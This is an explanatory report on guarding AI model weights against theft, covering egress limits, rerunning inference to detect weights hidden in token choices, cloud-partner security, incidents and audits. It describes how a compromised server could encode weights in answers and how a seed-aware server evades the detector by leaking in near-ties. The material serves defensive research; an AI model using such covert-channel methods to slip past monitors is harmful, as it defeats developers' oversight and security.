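Weights are large files, and a limit on egress, the data leaving a site, can make them slow to steal. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte (TB), or 8 × 10^12 bits. At 1 Gbit/s, sending it takes 8,000 seconds:

| Maximum outgoing rate | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days |

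Compressing the model to four bits per weight would halve these times. A limit only delays theft, so a nine-day transfer helps the defender only if someone notices it within nine days.

Anthropic announced preliminary egress limits in May 2025, as one of more than 100 security controls. It hoped eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had broken deeply into its systems would have great difficulty taking the weights before being detected. The company said it had already had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why for this work, and that it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

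A site that serves users cannot disconnect from the network, and a low limit on outgoing data would cut off most of them. If a million people each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the site needs 1.6 Gbit/s for text alone. At that rate, someone could send out a terabyte of weights in less than an hour and a half. A limit of 10 Mbit/s would leave room for only about 6,000 users.

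Limiting how much data each server can send doesn't by itself prevent theft of the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference* considers an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server may send 10 Mbit/s, the attacker can take a terabyte of weights in 80 seconds. The developer therefore also has to limit the total sent from all its sites, but that limit must still be high enough to serve its customers.

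### Checking what the answers carry

The remaining option is to make sure outgoing traffic consists of genuine answers. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next token, and a compromised server could use those choices to encode the weights. It might write "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1, while an accomplice posing as a customer collected the answers and rebuilt the weights from them. Simple filters can catch long strings of numbers or strange text, but these answers would look normal.

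*Verifying LLM Inference* proposes rerunning the model to expose such choices:

1. The system fixes a random seed for each answer. The seed is a number that determines every random choice the model will make.
2. The server generates the answer and sends it to the user.
3. A separate, better-protected machine receives the prompt, the answer and the seed, and works out which token the model should have chosen at each point.
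4. If the server chose a different token, the machine judges whether an innocent cause is plausible.

Step 3 is typically three to ten times as fast as generating the answer, because the machine can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. However, the checking machine needs its own copy of the weights, which the developer must also protect. A cryptographic proof could avoid the rerun, but for models of Llama 2's size it takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Rerunning also can't detect a leak if a correctly running model reveals its weights, because the rerun will give the same answer.

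Step 4 is necessary because rounding differences affect any rerun and can change which token wins when two are almost tied. In tests on one model with 30 billion weights, the method reduced the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5%. At a site that sends 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in its abstract but 0.01% in its introduction. If the rate applies to each token, a site that produces a billion tokens a day would have ten million or 100,000 false alarms daily, too many in either case for staff to investigate one by one.

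*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the 2025 rule on four small models by raising an alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. This raised an alarm on nearly every stream of honest traffic and missed one type of attack completely. The 2025 paper did not specify how to combine evidence over time, so this tested one way of using its rule, but the result shows that a rule for single tokens is not enough.

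Their alternative keeps a running score for a whole series of answers. The score starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by:

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is the highest plausible rate of such answers in honest traffic, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. Suppose q is 5% and λ is 2. A suspicious answer then multiplies the score by 2.9, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.9. At the honest rate of 5%, these changes balance on average. If an attack makes 30% of answers suspicious, the score grows by about 28% per answer and reaches the alarm level of 200 after about 22 answers.

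The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch. The chance that honest traffic will cause an alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. Half of that 1% allows for errors in estimating q.

The method caught every simulated attack by a server that didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. A server that knows the seed can hide data only in near-ties, but it is harder to catch because honest mismatches also occur there. One model's server leaked 0.026 bits per token and was caught after a median of 85 answers. Another leaked 0.030 bits per token and was never caught in the simulated series of 250 answers.

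At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a terabyte takes about 260 trillion tokens. A fleet that produces a trillion tokens a day would need about nine months, even if the attacker controlled every server. A single server producing 5,000 tokens a second would need more than 1,600 years.

Small secrets can leak much faster than weights, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. Leaking a 256-bit decryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, or less than two seconds of that server's output. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it. Developers therefore need to guard encrypted backups too, and keep keys away from the software that writes the answers.

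The normal rate of mismatches depends on the combination of model, hardware and software, and in these tests it ranged from 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens. A developer whose sites use different equipment would therefore have to measure the rate for each setup, and again after a major software change.

### Weights on other companies' machines

A developer that rents machines does not directly control much of the security around its weights. In 2025, Anthropic said that partners hosting its models had to provide equivalent security, including approval for access, audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders. Its standard, ASL-3, was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It did not cover states that target the company specifically or "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. ASL-3 is closest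 to SL3 on RAND's separate scale.

In a forum post, Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting this standard, because a corporate espionage team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft with an executive's support would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines that ran Anthropic's models. One Anthropic employee replied that the protections applied in every cloud environment, but could not discuss particular partnerships. Another counted people with authorized access at partner companies as insiders, so the standard did not cover an attack by the most privileged of them.

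Habryka thought most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard instead of 50 to 100. The second employee doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorized access to weights, and thought such a theft unlikely. Habryka also thought it unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

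The argument over definitions would matter less if outsiders knew whether the hardware could keep weights secret from someone with physical access to it. If it could, an executive's access to the building would not be enough to obtain them. Anthropic understandably withholds the details because they could help an attacker, but this leaves customers and regulators to rely on its word.

Sending weights to a foreign site can also be an export. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. BIS never enforced the rule and later repealed it. Under the rule, BIS would have learned from license applications about some of the foreign sites that held such weights. The remote-access rule of November 2026 regulates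 chips and who uses them, so it doesn't provide that information.

### Known incidents

The clearest recent loss involved Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company with more than 10,000 customers, which suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines and used that access to run an unauthorized workload on them, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

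Fireworks initially said it had found no evidence that anyone had reached its customers' models. According to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, it later reported an "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a few accounts. A Chinese report by Yang (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, says the incomplete models included weights. The attackers apparently wanted to resell access to AI services, so the weights may not have been their target. The intruders came through a supplier's supplier, which is more worrying for a customer than their motive.

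In April 2026, Fortune (2026) repeated a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat group had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos model without permission since the day it was announced. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating. Using a model on someone else's machines doesn't give the user its weights, so this was a failure of access control but not a known loss of weights.

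Weights have leaked before, including those of Mistral's Miqu-70B. There appears to be no public confirmation that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading developer's most advanced model. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a developer may not notice that its weights were copied, or may choose not to disclose it.

### One site or ten

Each new site brings more staff and suppliers, and perhaps another government that can demand access. Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year of losing a copy of the weights, and the sites fail independently. With ten sites, the chance that at least one of them loses a copy is:

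1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

Over five years, the chance is about 39%. To bring the fleet's yearly risk back to 1%, the developer would have to cut the risk at each site to about 0.1%.

The sites are unlikely to be fully independent. If their only weakness were a flaw in software they all used, they would all fail together or not at all, and the fleet's risk would be 1%, the same as for one site. Such a shared failure would let a thief take ten times as many chips as a failure at one site, but nine more copies of the weights would add almost nothing to the first complete copy.

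For the same reason, a developer can reduce the damage from a breach by keeping different models at different sites, but not by copying one model to more sites. If a developer keeps all its models, checkpoints and training code in one building, an intruder there may get all of them, and a fire or an attack could stop the whole service. A reasonable compromise is to run the most capable model at a few well-protected sites and send smaller models to the rest. Having fewer sites to protect to the highest level would also save money, although distant users might wait slightly longer for answers.

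Keeping weights in a few places would also help with oversight. Scher and Thiergart note that many policies would require monitoring every running copy of a model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data center and monitoring that data center closely.

### What can an outsider verify?

Protection against theft is easier to confirm for chips than for weights, because an inspector can recount the chips, while an auditor of weights has to examine the controls that protect them.

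Some of those checks resemble ordinary audits. If an auditor picks 59 entries at random from the access log and finds a valid second approval for each, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the logged requests lacked one. The auditor can also compare the log with the keys the key server issued. Neither check detects access that bypassed both the log and the key server.

A more demanding test is to place a one-terabyte dummy file where the weights would be and hire a team to steal it. A successful theft reveals a real weakness, but a better team might still succeed after a failed attempt. Anthropic reported that it used penetration testers and held several security certifications, and that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its early ASL-3 design. It did not describe those suggestions, so readers cannot judge how serious the problems were or whether the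 company fixed them all.

An auditor can come closer to counting by metering egress. A meter on every cable that leaves a site can record how much data passes without reading any of it. If a storage site has sent out only 300 gigabytes (GB) in a year, nobody can have sent a 1 TB model, or even a 500 GB compressed version, through those cables that year. To conclude that no copy left the site that year, the auditor also has to know that there were no unmetered connections and that nobody carried out a drive.

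A busy serving site sends too much data for a meter alone to protect the weights, but checking the site's answers could limit how much stolen data they carry. If a site sends 1 TB a day and at most 0.5% of that can carry stolen data, no more than 5 GB of the model can leak each day, and leaking the compressed version would take at least 100 days. An attacker who controlled ten such sites would need only ten days, so the auditor has to add the sites' allowances together.

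This kind of assurance weakens over time, because the amount of data that could have leaked keeps growing while the model stays the same size. After 100 days, the auditor could no longer use the meters to rule out the theft of a complete compressed copy. Replacing the model would restart the calculation for the new weights, but the old ones would still be worth stealing for as long as someone could use them. The meters also don't cover the time before the auditor installed them.
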